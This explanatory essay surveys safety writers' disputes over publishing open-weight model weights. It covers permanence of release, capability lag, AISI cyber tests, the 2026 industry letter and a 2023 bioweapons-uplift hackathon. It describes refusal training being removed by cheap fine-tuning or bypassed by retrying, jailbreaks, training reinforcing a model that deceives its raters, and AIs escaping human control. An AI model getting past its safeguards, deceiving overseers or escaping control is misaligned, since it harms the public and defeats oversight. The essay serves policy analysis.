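# How LessWrong and AI safety writers disagree about releasing open-weight models

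## Open-weight models and the people who argue about them

A large language model consists of weights, which are numbers set during training, and a comparatively short program that uses them to generate text from input text. The weights determine how the model behaves, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on their own servers. Other developers, including Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, have released open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Older writing often calls these models "open source".

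Since 2023, people who worry about catastrophe from advanced AI have argued with one another over whether developers should publish model weights. They mostly agree about the danger but disagree about whether publishing weights adds to it, and how capable a model has to be before it does.

### What a download allows

Most people use a model through API access, which means they send requests to the developer's servers and get answers back. The developer can monitor that traffic, block dangerous requests with automatic filters, close accounts, fix a safeguard after someone finds a way around it, and withdraw the model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models, meaning those at or near the highest capability reached so far. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) points out that a developer who releases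 weights permanently gives up all of these measures.

A person with the weights can run the model on private machines, without sending prompts to the developer, and can keep one version for as long as they like. They can also fine-tune it, which means training the finished model further to add a skill or remove its refusals. (Some developers offer fine-tuning through an API too, but they can inspect the job and turn it down.) Anyone with the weights also has white-box access, meaning they can read and change the model's internals, while an API customer sees only inputs and outputs.

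Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and this safeguard stays in the weights after release. But AISI says the training is often easy to reverse for anyone who has the weights. It also had little effect in the institute's own tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused a few hacking tasks, and the testers got past the refusals by trying again.

A release is also permanent. The developer can delete the file from its own page but cannot reach the copies on other people's disks, and those people can pass them on. Hedlin (2026) writes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that there is no "kill switch". A developer who withholds weights can still publish them later, but one who publishes and then discovers a dangerous ability can do little except warn people. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, observes in *Import AI 465* that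 most ideas about AI safety policy assume a small number of companies running proprietary models, where someone can step in with filters or identity checks. Powerful downloadable models remove that point of control.

The largest open-weight models are harder to run than to download. The weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3 fill 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars of hardware to operate at full capacity. Most individuals can't afford that hardware, but they can pay a company that runs the models. When Moonshot published K3's weights, Willison found seven companies already renting out the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access. Smaller open models run on a personal computer.

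Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes open weights from full open source, which also requires releasing the training data and code so that outsiders can replicate the model as well as use it. Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, meets that standard, but the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM families do not. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that none of the sixteen notable open releases it checked included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Licences can restrict users further. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, explains that Meta's Muse Spark Open requires larger companies to negotiate a separate agreement and binds every user to an acceptable-use policy. Such terms may restrain a company with lawyers, but they don't stop a criminal who already has the weights.

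### The forums and the three positions

LessWrong, which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, is a forum for long essays on reasoning and AI. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out where money and effort do the most good. Many of them have made AI risk a priority. The two sites share many writers, some of whom also keep blogs. Scott Alexander, one of the group's most widely read bloggers, describes it in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026) as a "loose band" of safety advocates, effective altruists, rationalists and pause activists. Their central fear is loss of control, also called AI takeover, in which AI systems act against human interests and people can no longer stop them.

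People who share that fear can still disagree about releasing weights, because a release has several effects at once. It lets researchers outside the big companies study the model, but also lets criminals use it. It may speed up AI development generally. It also reduces a few companies' control over the technology, which some of these writers consider a safety benefit. How a person weighs these effects depends a good deal on where they expect catastrophe to come from. Beren Millidge (2023), in *Open source AI has been vital for alignment*, attributes almost all of the existential risk to the large labs that push capabilities forward, so he thinks an open model some way behind them adds little risk. Someone who expects that model's developer to keep releasing stronger ones will reach a different conclusion. Writers also disagree about uplift, the central issue in much of the bioweapons dispute,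 which is the amount a model helps someone do harm beyond what search engines, books and other existing tools already allow.

Nora Belrose, Quintin Pope and Millidge are the main advocates of openness. They hold that alignment research, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, needs many people with hands-on access to models, and that restrictions would slow that research and concentrate power.

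Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, wants developers to stop publishing frontier weights because a release is permanent and lets anyone remove the safeguards.

Many others would tolerate releases now and oppose them at some higher level of capability. Ryan Greenblatt gives the most detailed version of this view in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025). He puts the chance of AI takeover at roughly 30 percent, but still advises people who share that worry not to campaign against releases at the capability level then expected. Richard Ngo, in *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, starts from a strong presumption in favour of openness but expects attack to outpace defence in the long run. This camp is not sharply separate from the first, because Millidge also names circumstances in which open models would become a net harm.

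### Why the argument took shape in 2023

Alexander recalls an earlier round of this argument, in which several people, himself included, objected to OpenAI's original 2016 plan to be open. They assumed that advanced AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, and that anyone with a copy could then become a frontier lab. Training turned out to need vast computing power, so in Alexander's view a person who downloads a model today can use it but cannot improve on it. He finds this less frightening than what he had expected.

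Meta made the question practical. In February 2023 it gave AI researchers free access to LLaMA, a family of language models, including the weights, while OpenAI and Google offered their models only through an API, according to an IEEE Spectrum report reproduced in beSpacific's *Protesters Decry Meta’s “Irreversible Proliferation” of AI*. The model soon leaked beyond its intended users, and by 8 March Guzman (2023) was reporting on the resulting argument in *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I*. In July Meta released Llama 2 free for research and commercial use. Mark Zuckerberg's reason was that a more open ecosystem "would unlock more progress" (Fortune, 2023).

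Meanwhile, the safety community was debating whether to pause AI development. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and in September the EA Forum held a written debate on the idea. In that debate, Belrose (2023) argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that a pause would limit alignment researchers to weak models, raise the risk of a sudden jump in capability when it ended, and drive development underground or abroad. The essay contains little about publishing weights, but its argument relies on the claim that neural networks are "white boxes", whose internals researchers can read and edit at will. Outside the labs, that is true only of models whose weights are available. Pope's contribution to the debate, "AI is centralizing by default; let's not make it worse", was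 about the concentration of power.

On 29 September, less than two weeks after Belrose's essay appeared, protesters gathered at Meta's office in San Francisco to demand an end to "irreversible proliferation", a phrase also used in insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023). The LessWrong announcement, *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29)* (Elmore, 2023), called Meta's models "fundamentally unsafe" because anyone could remove their safety measures, and anticipated more advanced models with more dangerous abilities. Forum readers were divided. One commenter replied that Meta's models trailed the frontier, so the benefit of wide access for safety research might well outweigh the risk. Another pointed out that Meta had also published base models, which had never had safety training. Others worried about tactics, arguing that giving a model away looks generous to most people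 and that a protest against it might make the companies with stronger closed models look better by comparison.

Elizabeth Seger, a policy researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, led a long report on the risks and benefits of sharing models, which she discussed on the podcast AXRP in November 2023. That month, Millidge complained that many alignment researchers were pressing labs to keep their models closed and trying to get governments to suppress open development. He defended open models, but only if they stayed well behind the leading labs' models.

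### Open models in late 2026

The gap Millidge relied on is now short. It is usually measured as the capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching some ability and an open-weight model matching it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag for each major open release by finding the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on a common index of general capability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 points, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Labs may have had private models at those levels earlier, so the true lag could be longer.

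In Raschka's figures, the gap between open and closed models has not shrunk steadily. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published it on 4 November. A large open release can close most of the gap until the closed labs put out new models.

Chinese companies make most of the leading models. The testing firm Artificial Analysis scored these highest among open-weight models in mid-November, before Ergo came out, on the comparison page Artificial Analysis' *开放权重模型比较* ("comparison of open-weight models"):

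| Model | Maker | Country | Parameters | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | China | 2.8 trillion | 46 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | China | 552 billion | 33 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | China | 753 billion | 32 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | United States | 594 billion | 31 |

The drop after the first row is large, so the lag of about three months describes one model and is weak evidence about open models in general. American developers have partly caught up with Chinese ones. Lambert counted more than twenty Chinese open-weight models ahead of the best Western one until Meta released Muse Spark Open and the startup Reflection introduced Beam in October. Webster says Chinese firms release their models because doing so brings attention, investors and talent, and because a shortage of chips makes it hard for them to serve many users themselves. Beijing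 could stop the releases but has so far chosen not to.

AISI's results on hacking carry more weight in the safety debate than general indexes, because the indexes do not measure danger directly. The institute gave models 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws and breaking cryptography. It also had them attack simulated networks. One of these attacks, on a corporate network, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. On the long attack, it got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. The institute therefore estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

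AISI treats the upper figure as weaker evidence because it comes from a small number of simulated networks with no active defenders. The testers also made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so the results probably understate those models' abilities slightly. The comparison excludes Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen in April 2026. AISI does not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps as quickly.

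Other estimates are similar. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* put the general lag at three to five months in July, down from a debated six to nine months, and Mozilla cites an average of about four months from the research group Epoch AI. Alexander uses a figure of about six months and says it has held for several years. His claim is hard to reconcile with AISI's measurements, at least for hacking.

### The letter of July 2026 and Amodei's reply

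Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights on the 27th. The model performed nearly as well as the leading American models, and amid reports that US officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open models, the technology industry organised to defend them. Microsoft's open letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had signatures from 235 companies by early August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI signed, as did EleutherAI and Goodfire, which study the internals of models.

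Most of the letter is about economics. It argues that open weights let small firms build on advanced models cheaply, keep markets competitive, and free customers from dependence on one supplier. It concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But it argues that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable strength, and that a broad community of outside researchers will find flaws and build safeguards that a few closed companies would miss. Belrose and Millidge had made a similar argument about outside researchers three years earlier.

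Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported, and some critics accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on Anthropic's website on 27 July, "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models." He wrote that models without dangerous capabilities are a public good, and that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would protect American AI companies but do nothing about bad actors, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. But he said open weights may carry more risk than closed models, because guardrails and monitoring are hard to apply and a release "cannot be withdrawn". He instead called for keeping advanced chips out of China, acting against industrial-scale distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), and requiring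 safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

Amodei agreed with much of the letter's economic case. He rejected its assumptions that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He feared the reverse in biology, because a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while a defence takes years to build and distribute. He thought tests before release should settle such questions.

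Amodei's statement does not say what should happen to an open model that fails. Alexander called the statement ambiguous for this reason. He said the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, so support for harmless ones may soon mean little. The two sides also don't divide neatly by commercial interest. Anthropic sells access to closed models, but so do Google and OpenAI, which signed, while Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on. Some supporters of open weights suspected the safety community of leading the opposition, but Alexander reported that most of its organisations had stayed quietly neutral. He was neutral himself, partly because he thought a campaign for restrictions would use up political goodwill and fail.

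## How Belrose, Pope and Millidge connect open models to alignment research

The research case for publishing weights rests on four claims: alignment advances mainly through experiment, the strongest experimental tools need white-box access, most people outside the big labs can get that access only from released weights, and those people's work is valuable enough to matter. Belrose defends the claims about experiment and white-box access in a September 2023 essay for a debate on pausing AI, but does not argue there that anyone should publish weights. In an essay two months later, Millidge adds the two claims about outsiders and argues for publishing weights. Pope agrees with Belrose about white-box access, but his essay in the pause debate is about who ends up controlling AI.

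### Learning by experiment

Belrose notes that nobody gets a complex system right on the first attempt. Engineers improve software and cars by finding a fault, trying a fix and checking whether it worked. Belrose argues that a pause would break this loop because researchers would have to test their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4, which developers could already align fairly well.

The evidence for this is historical. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing close to a general intelligence to experiment on, so they wrote theory, argued philosophy on LessWrong and ran toy experiments. Belrose has a low opinion of the results, and notes that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), then at the forefront of the theoretical work, has admitted failure. Progress came with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers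 and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. This history supports experiment over theory more strongly than it supports openness, because Belrose's main examples of success are OpenAI and Anthropic, which used RLHF on models they kept closed.

The claim about white-box access depends on how training works. A developer chooses a score, such as how highly people rate the answers. The backpropagation algorithm then calculates, for every weight at once, which direction of change would improve the score. The training program moves each weight a small step in that direction and repeats the process many times, a method called gradient descent. Nobody can do this to a brain, because electrodes reach only a tiny fraction of a person's 86 billion neurons, so parents and teachers rely on examples, rewards and punishments. Belrose argues that a network could hardly hide a murderous plan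 from gradient descent, because the plan would be part of the calculation and would not improve the score.

Belrose and Pope repeated the argument in a late 2023 essay, "AI is easy to control". Sam Marks, an alignment researcher, answered it in a comment under Byrnes (2023), *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. Marks pointed out that human raters reward what looks good to them, so if a model can raise its score by misleading them, training will strengthen the deception, even with full access to the weights.

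### Millidge's case for outsiders

Millidge also expects alignment to come from practical tinkering rather than a theoretical breakthrough. In November 2023 he estimated that even the largest labs had no more than about 50 people each working on interpretability and alignment, or a few hundred in total, and that universities and hobbyists could supply orders of magnitude more. He conceded that a lab researcher may get more done than a PhD student. But he argued that labs tend to try the same ideas, because they organise research as large team projects and follow one another's work closely, while scattered outsiders try more varied ones.

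In his account, these outsiders can do little through an API because common techniques need access to a model's internals. Probing looks for concepts in the model's internal activity, activation addition alters that activity while the model runs to steer its output, and RLHF changes the weights. Millidge says that almost nothing useful for alignment is possible through inputs and outputs alone, which is too strong. API customers can search for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) and measure dangerous abilities, though such testing finds more problems than it fixes. Some developers also sell fine-tuning. Belrose is less absolute too, telling Byrnes that even with prompt engineering alone, people would be better placed with AIs than with humans because they can run many controlled experiments on AIs.

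To show what open models have contributed, Millidge imagines a 2019 decree banning any further release of large models. BERT, which Google had published in 2018, would have been the last large open language model. GPT-2, Llama and the image generator Stable Diffusion would have stayed private. Some research would have continued, since people had already probed BERT extensively and had traced circuits, small groups of neurons that perform a task together, in image-recognition networks. But Millidge thinks the field would have lost almost all its recent interpretability work on language models, which relied especially on GPT-2 and Llama. That includes work on sparse coding, a way of separating a network's internal activity into features that people can label, to which small groups as well as Anthropic made significant contributions. The field would also have lost eight months of public experiments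 with RLHF after Llama came out. Before then, almost only the big labs had used the technique.

This is good evidence that released models made a large body of research possible. Ngo, who worries more than Millidge about attackers, agrees in *Some thoughts on open-source AI* that these models have been very valuable for alignment and central to interpretability. The thought experiment is weaker evidence that the models had to be released to everyone, because the labs in Millidge's imagined world share nothing, and he does not consider what they might have shared with selected researchers if a public release had been impossible.

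### Public release or access for the developer

Critics took "white box" to mean that researchers understand what happens inside a network. Nate Soares of MIRI objected in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (2023) that having the weights is far from understanding the network. Pope replied that the claim had "~nothing to do with mech interp" (mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer a network's workings). He meant that people can control a system better by training its weights directly than by acting on it from outside, even if they have no idea how it works.

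On that reading, the argument gives no reason to publish a model's weights, because OpenAI can run gradient descent on GPT-4 without sharing them. Pope's point explains why a developer might succeed in controlling its own model, and it would hold even if no open models existed.

Pope argues that jailbreaks are not evidence that AI is uncontrollable, because a jailbroken model is following the control technique that someone applied most recently. The developer of a closed model can respond with more training. But anyone who downloads an open model can train their copy after the developer does, so the easier models are to control, the less the original developer can promise about how they will behave. Alexander concludes in Astral Codex Ten that nobody can permanently align an open model against either misuse or loss of control.

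Interpretability gives outsiders a reason to want the weights, so the case for release depends on Millidge's version of the argument. Even then, a developer could share the weights only with vetted researchers or run their experiments on its own servers. Meta tried the first approach in 2022, when it offered the largest version of OPT, its imitation of GPT-3, to researchers on request. It did much the same in 2023 with LLaMA, which leaked within weeks. Sharing weights widely with researchers therefore risks making them public. Running the experiments in-house reduces that risk, but the company then decides who may study its model and which questions they may ask.

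### What Belrose and Pope have written about release

People often count Belrose and Pope as advocates of open weights, partly by inference. When they launched the website AI Optimism in late 2023, a commenter on the EA Forum thought they wanted policies such as open-sourcing because they expected AI to go well. Belrose explained on LessWrong that "optimism" meant a belief that alignment is easy, together with a couple of ethical and political values.

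One could draw the same inference from Belrose's job, which Belrose's forum profile lists as head of interpretability at EleutherAI. EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* had argued that releasing a model like GPT-3 would be good for society on balance because it would enable more safety research. That is the organisation's position, and it shows that the research argument is older than the 2023 essays. Belrose discussed the question personally in February 2024, in a subscribers' segment of Wright's *Interpreting AI’s Acceleration* (2024) titled "To open source or not to open source AI?"

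Pope has touched on open models without recommending a policy. When someone on the EA Forum dismissed Meta's AI work, Pope answered that OPT was the most powerful language model with publicly available weights, and that Meta was six months behind DeepMind, not six years. In an October 2023 debate published as *AI Alignment Is Solved?!*, Liron Shapira suggested that one malevolent person in a basement could modify an open model and start it towards becoming a ruthless optimiser. Pope replied that such a system would be very hard to create and probably no more capable than the alternatives. He was judging what is technically likely, and would presumably have said the same about a closed model.

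Pope argued at length that AI will concentrate power. An AI's owner can choose everything it sees, retrain it, edit its internals and test a manipulation on as many copies as needed, which no employer can do to a person. Because training the best models is also expensive, he expected governments, companies and rich individuals to be able to buy extremely loyal intelligence. He thought GPT-4 was already good enough to search a population's messages for dissent.

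Pope opposed only some kinds of regulation on these grounds. He wrote that a pause that bound every leading lab equally would probably spread power, because others could catch up. He was more afraid of rules that give some people lasting privileged access to the best AI, and of an approval panel with broad discretion to veto uses it dislikes.

Open weights are an obvious remedy for concentrated power, though Pope's essay does not propose them. Cheap API access would also give ordinary people strong models, but the provider could withdraw it. Millidge explicitly connects open models to the distribution of power. He accepts that proliferation makes it harder for a single AI to gain control of the world, and he welcomes this because he doubts that any company has both the competence to align such an AI and trustworthy values. This argument supports releasing weights to the whole public, whereas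 the research argument might only require giving scientists access. Its weakness is that downloading a model does not enable people to build the next one.

### How a 1 percent risk changes the calculation

In "AI is easy to control", Pope and Belrose put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 percent. In forum comments, Belrose gave 1 to 2 percent for a catastrophe from failed technical alignment, and 30 to 40 percent for tyranny if a global pause worked. Someone with these estimates will naturally worry more about controls on AI than about the models, although Belrose did not expect a pause to work, and a rule about weights is a much smaller intervention than a worldwide halt.

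A low starting risk also makes each release seem less dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that open releases raise the chance of an AI takeover by a tenth. That adds 0.1 percentage points to a starting risk of 1 percent, but 3 points to Greenblatt's 30 percent.

The same estimate also shrinks the benefit, however, because if alignment is nearly solved, additional alignment researchers can do little to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Pope told Shapira that alignment had been "basically solved", and compared it to car suspension in the 1960s. Parts from that time would fail in a modern high-performance car, but engineers knew how to design new ones. On this view, researchers need to keep working on each new generation of models, but humanity's survival hardly depends on whether outsiders join in. The research argument fits better with the position of Millidge, who treats alignment as a problem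 that still needs many people. Pope and Belrose have to rely more on the fear of concentrated power to justify releasing open models.

Byrnes thinks the 1 percent estimate is far too low even if control turns out to be technically easy. Some people who badly want something, such as victory in a war, a fortune or a famous result, will conclude that the best way to get it is to build an AI that wants it too. Others will think it unethical to make AIs with no aspirations of their own, will trust guardrails that do not work, or will just want to see what happens. Byrnes expects such an AI to escape human control for good if it is capable enough and its goal is stronger than its habits of obedience. He therefore expects supervised and power-seeking AIs to coexist, with the result depending on regulation and on whether defence can keep up with attack. He leans towards pessimism and is very uncertain,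 but he does not believe that careful reasoning can produce an estimate as low as 1 percent.

Seth Herd argued in a comment on the post that if many people have access to powerful AI, someone will soon make a mistake with it or use it destructively. Belrose's reply to Byrnes defended the technical claims but did not address this argument. The argument barely applies to GPT-2 or the first Llama, which could not have escaped anyone's control, so Byrnes and Millidge may both have been right about the models they were considering.

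### Whether releases speed up capabilities more

Releasing an open-weight model also helps people who want to make AI more capable. It draws newcomers into machine learning and makes their experiments cheaper, and the products they build attract investment. If this makes artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrive sooner, alignment researchers have less time.

Millidge grants that open weights help capabilities research but thinks a ban would hurt alignment research more. Companies have commercial reasons to pursue capabilities whether or not anyone publishes weights. They can gather data and test new architectures in private, and API access is enough for most products. Alignment research has no comparable source of money and depends more on access to model internals.

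LessWrong users argued over the point in early 2024. Some noted that the weights of Llama and of xAI's Grok had revealed no important training secrets. One added that safety researchers mostly want to check the properties of a finished model, which a release provides, while capabilities researchers study how to train better ones. Their opponents cited Stable Diffusion, whose users had found new ways to control images, merge models and keep characters consistent. They also credited it with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that needs relatively little compute, but Microsoft researchers had published LoRA in 2021, a year before Stable Diffusion came out.

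A more worrying possibility, which one commenter attributed to EleutherAI co-founder Connor Leahy, is that existing models are already close to AGI and mainly need better scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it plan and use tools. If so, a release would lead far more people to work on scaffolding.

A related worry is that many people experimenting with an open model will find its overhangs sooner. Overhangs are abilities that a model already has but nobody has yet drawn out. Millidge replies that someone will exploit an overhang eventually, so the mistake is creating it, and he compares the objection to relying on secrecy in computer security. But even if exploitation is certain, delaying it can be worthwhile because it gives defenders time.

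Belrose describes alignment and capabilities as almost inseparable, and gives this as a reason not to pause. If that is right, outsiders who work on open models will advance both, and a release cannot favour safety by much, which is a problem for Millidge. Millidge's answer is most convincing for interpretability, which few companies need to sell a product, and least convincing for fine-tuning, because the skills that make a model better behaved can also make it more useful.

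### Which open models researchers use

Past releases could have been valuable for research even if the next one would not be. The largest GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, and the largest open model of 2026 has more than a thousand times as many. If small models are enough for most safety research, developers could publish those and keep the largest ones private with little loss to that research. Millidge doubts that GPT-2 would have been enough, but he also suspects that, if everyone could coordinate, the best course would have been to pause at around the level of GPT-3. He wrote in 2023 that researchers were still in the early stages of learning from such models.

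A forum commenter made the same case about DeepSeek in 2025, saying that safety researchers had barely used its large models and worked on small ones. Cost is probably one reason, since many of the PhD students and hobbyists Millidge counts can't afford the hardware needed to read or change a large model's internals. If they rent a large open model instead, they get text back, just as they would from a closed one.

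DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, is the best counterexample. At the time, OpenAI hid the raw reasoning of its reasoning models from users. R1 showed its reasoning in full, and anyone with enough hardware could alter the model and watch the reasoning change. DeepSeek also trained much smaller models on R1's outputs and published them. Some run on a single graphics card, so a student can study reasoning that a small model learned from a large one. However, DeepSeek could have published the small models without releasing R1.

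In 2026, AISI tested two large open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, to measure how dangerous they were. The tests provide little evidence about whether outsiders need such models to make AI safer.

The need for open weights is clearest for behaviour that weak models do not show, such as recognising a test or keeping up a deception through a long task. Studying the internal causes of that behaviour requires the weights of a strong model, which outsiders can now get because Kimi K3 is so close to the frontier. These weights are more useful to alignment researchers than any available in 2023, but Millidge's case for open models was conditional on their staying well behind the frontier.

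## The case for withholding future weights and the dispute over its evidence

In October 2023, a month before Millidge published his defence of open models, biosecurity researchers tried to show how a more capable open model could help a terrorist. Their colleague Jeff Kaufman, who works at the nonprofit SecureBio, posted their paper to LessWrong. The argument that followed was largely about whether anyone had evidence that open models make biological attacks easier.

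### The hackathon

*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) describes a hackathon at MIT with 17 participants, from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology. Each played a terrorist trying to obtain the virus behind the 1918 influenza pandemic. The researchers chose that virus because most people now have some immunity to it, so it would probably not spread.

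Participants questioned two versions of Llama-2-70B, then the largest open-weight model. Meta had trained one to refuse harmful requests. Other developers had fine-tuned the second, nicknamed "Spicy", to answer anything, and the researchers trained it further on published virology papers.

The researchers told participants to say openly that they intended to kill people, which a real terrorist would not do. The researchers did this to imitate a future model with nearly perfect safeguards. Llama 2 could recognise only blatant requests, so they used those and then examined how its refusals changed once someone had altered the weights.

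Meta's version almost always refused, while Spicy nearly always tried to help. The researchers checked the chat logs against a private list they had made of the information required for several routes to the virus. No participant collected everything for any route in the one to three hours available, although one came very close. Spicy's answers included made-up facts and references, which wasted a lot of the participants' time. The researchers, who could recognise its mistakes, got all the information for one route in under an hour.

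They estimated that training Llama-2-70B would cost an individual $3 million to $6 million in rented computing, while the fine-tuning that produced Spicy had cost about $200. They concluded that releasing the weights of a sufficiently capable model would spread the ability to acquire biological weapons, however good its original safeguards. They thought current models were arguably not yet that capable.

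They proposed making developers who publish weights, or fail to protect them from theft, liable for any catastrophe above a set size that someone causes with the model. These developers would also have to carry insurance against it. Owners of nuclear power plants already bear a similar responsibility. Insurance for a model with no dangerous biological ability would be cheap.

### 1a3orn's two tests

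The pseudonymous LessWrong writer 1a3orn answered in an essay, "Propaganda or Science". It mainly criticized the report on sharing models that Seger had led for the Centre for the Governance of AI, which gave biological weapons as one reason to keep some future models closed. 1a3orn checked whether the report's citations on biological weapons showed that a model provides information people cannot easily get from search engines, textbooks or videos. 1a3orn also checked whether they showed that a lack of such information is a serious obstacle to making a weapon, since an attacker may be held up mainly by materials, equipment or practical skill.

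None of the citations met both conditions. Anthropic had reported that experts spent more than 150 hours testing its models and found that an unrestricted one could help a bad actor somewhat, but it published no data that outsiders could check. Another source speculated about how models might help and called the risk speculative. In the most cited experiment, run by some of the hackathon's researchers, students asked chatbots about causing a pandemic, but there was no comparison group using ordinary search.

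The new paper had the same fault. Its authors knew that experts could find the information online, but did not measure how much of it the participants could have found without Llama. 1a3orn also objected to a revision of the paper. Critics had pointed out that Spicy's extra training used public virology papers, so any danger might come from those papers. The revised version stated that this training had made no appreciable difference, but reported no experiment comparing Spicy with and without it.

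1a3orn also suggested that Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism that had funded much of this work, might have got the results it wanted. That accusation is weaker than the criticism of the experiments. A commenter noted that Open Philanthropy had also funded the Future of Humanity Institute, where a researcher had written a paper arguing that knowledge is not the main obstacle to building a biological weapon. 1a3orn had cited that paper against the others.

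Other readers complained that 1a3orn was attacking a claim about existing models that Seger's report did not make. The report had disclaimed it in a footnote. 1a3orn admitted paying too little attention to the difference between current and future models, but thought the report also took advantage of that difference by describing dangers that might be far off and then recommending policies that would start soon.

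### What the authors conceded

One of the hackathon paper's authors replied on LessWrong that the team had considered a control group using Google and decided against it. The author agreed that without one, the paper could not show that current open models significantly increase the risk from non-experts. On the EA Forum, an author said they were personally quite uncertain whether Llama 2 was more useful than Google. Both replies based the case for withholding weights on future models.

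The authors expected those models to be dangerous because a good model works like a cheap expert. It can explain a protocol, interpret a failed experiment and answer follow-up questions, which a textbook cannot do. Because the same skills serve both weapons work and legitimate research, the LessWrong reply challenged anyone confident that models would not help with biological weapons to bet that the models would also have almost no effect on pharmaceutical research or biology in the next three to ten years.

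1a3orn responded that this argument applies to closed models as well. Its author had given the example of a newcomer asking an experienced colleague how to check whether a routine lab procedure had worked. Anyone could already ask a closed model that question through an API, because the question is innocent in itself. If most of the help comes from such questions, keeping weights private removes little of the danger.

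An experiment on the effect of releasing weights would therefore have to compare an unrestricted model with a closed one that still teaches ordinary biology. Comparing a model with a search engine shows only whether AI helps an attacker. The difference between the two models is not zero, because a company with a closed model can look for suspicious patterns across many questions and check its customers' identities, as the author wanted. The hackathon did not measure this difference either, because participants had to announce that they were terrorists.

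A commenter on the EA Forum asked why anyone would run a small, uncontrolled study of a current model to support a prediction about future ones. A respondent on LessWrong partly accepted this objection, saying that the team could perhaps have made its case without the hackathon, but that policymakers might have found the point less clear.

### Kaufman's argument for testing first

Kaufman (2023), in *Public Weights?*, thought his colleagues had shown that anyone can cheaply remove a published model's safeguards, but had confused this with the claim that current models, once altered, already help people cause a pandemic, which they had not shown. He guessed that a group without a language model would have done quite a bit worse in the hackathon, but a prediction market gave this only a 17 percent chance.

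His case for caution does not depend on that guess. A commenter had suggested that developers might agree to withhold weights later, when models became dangerous. Kaufman replied that a company can restrict or modify a private model if tests missed a harmful ability, but with a public model "you're out of luck". He therefore hoped developers would not publish even the next round of models, or at least not without thorough tests.

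1a3orn's criticism does not refute this argument, which requires only a reasonable chance that some coming model will be dangerous. But the argument gives no way to determine how large that chance must be. Every release is permanent, including GPT-2's, so permanence alone would justify withholding every model. Kaufman also acknowledged a downside to caution. He said a world where people could use language models only through a few heavily regulated companies would be a "massive loss of potential", and he saw no way to avoid it unless someone invented safeguards that users could not easily remove.

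1a3orn worried that regulation would become permanent. When a commenter proposed temporary regulation while researchers ran better tests, 1a3orn answered that regulators are very cautious, that rules tend to accumulate, and that some campaigners already wanted to lower the limits on AI training over time. 1a3orn would have worried much less about regulation that loosened when tests found no danger. The commenter then admitted that they did not expect the restrictions to end, because they expected the tests to confirm that open models were dangerous.

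That admission supports 1a3orn's suspicion, and the liability proposal is open to the same doubt. 1a3orn thought compulsory insurance would amount to a ban, and argued that a similar rule in 1995 would have prevented most open-source software. Defenders answered that insurers would charge little for a model that tests had shown to be safe. This works only if insurers trust the tests. They have no past AI-assisted pandemics to base a price on, so they might refuse to cover any strong model.

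Kaufman's argument can accommodate the worry if whoever imposes the tests says beforehand what result would allow a release. Otherwise, a requirement to test can become a ban. An expiry date would also help, although a legislature could renew the rule.

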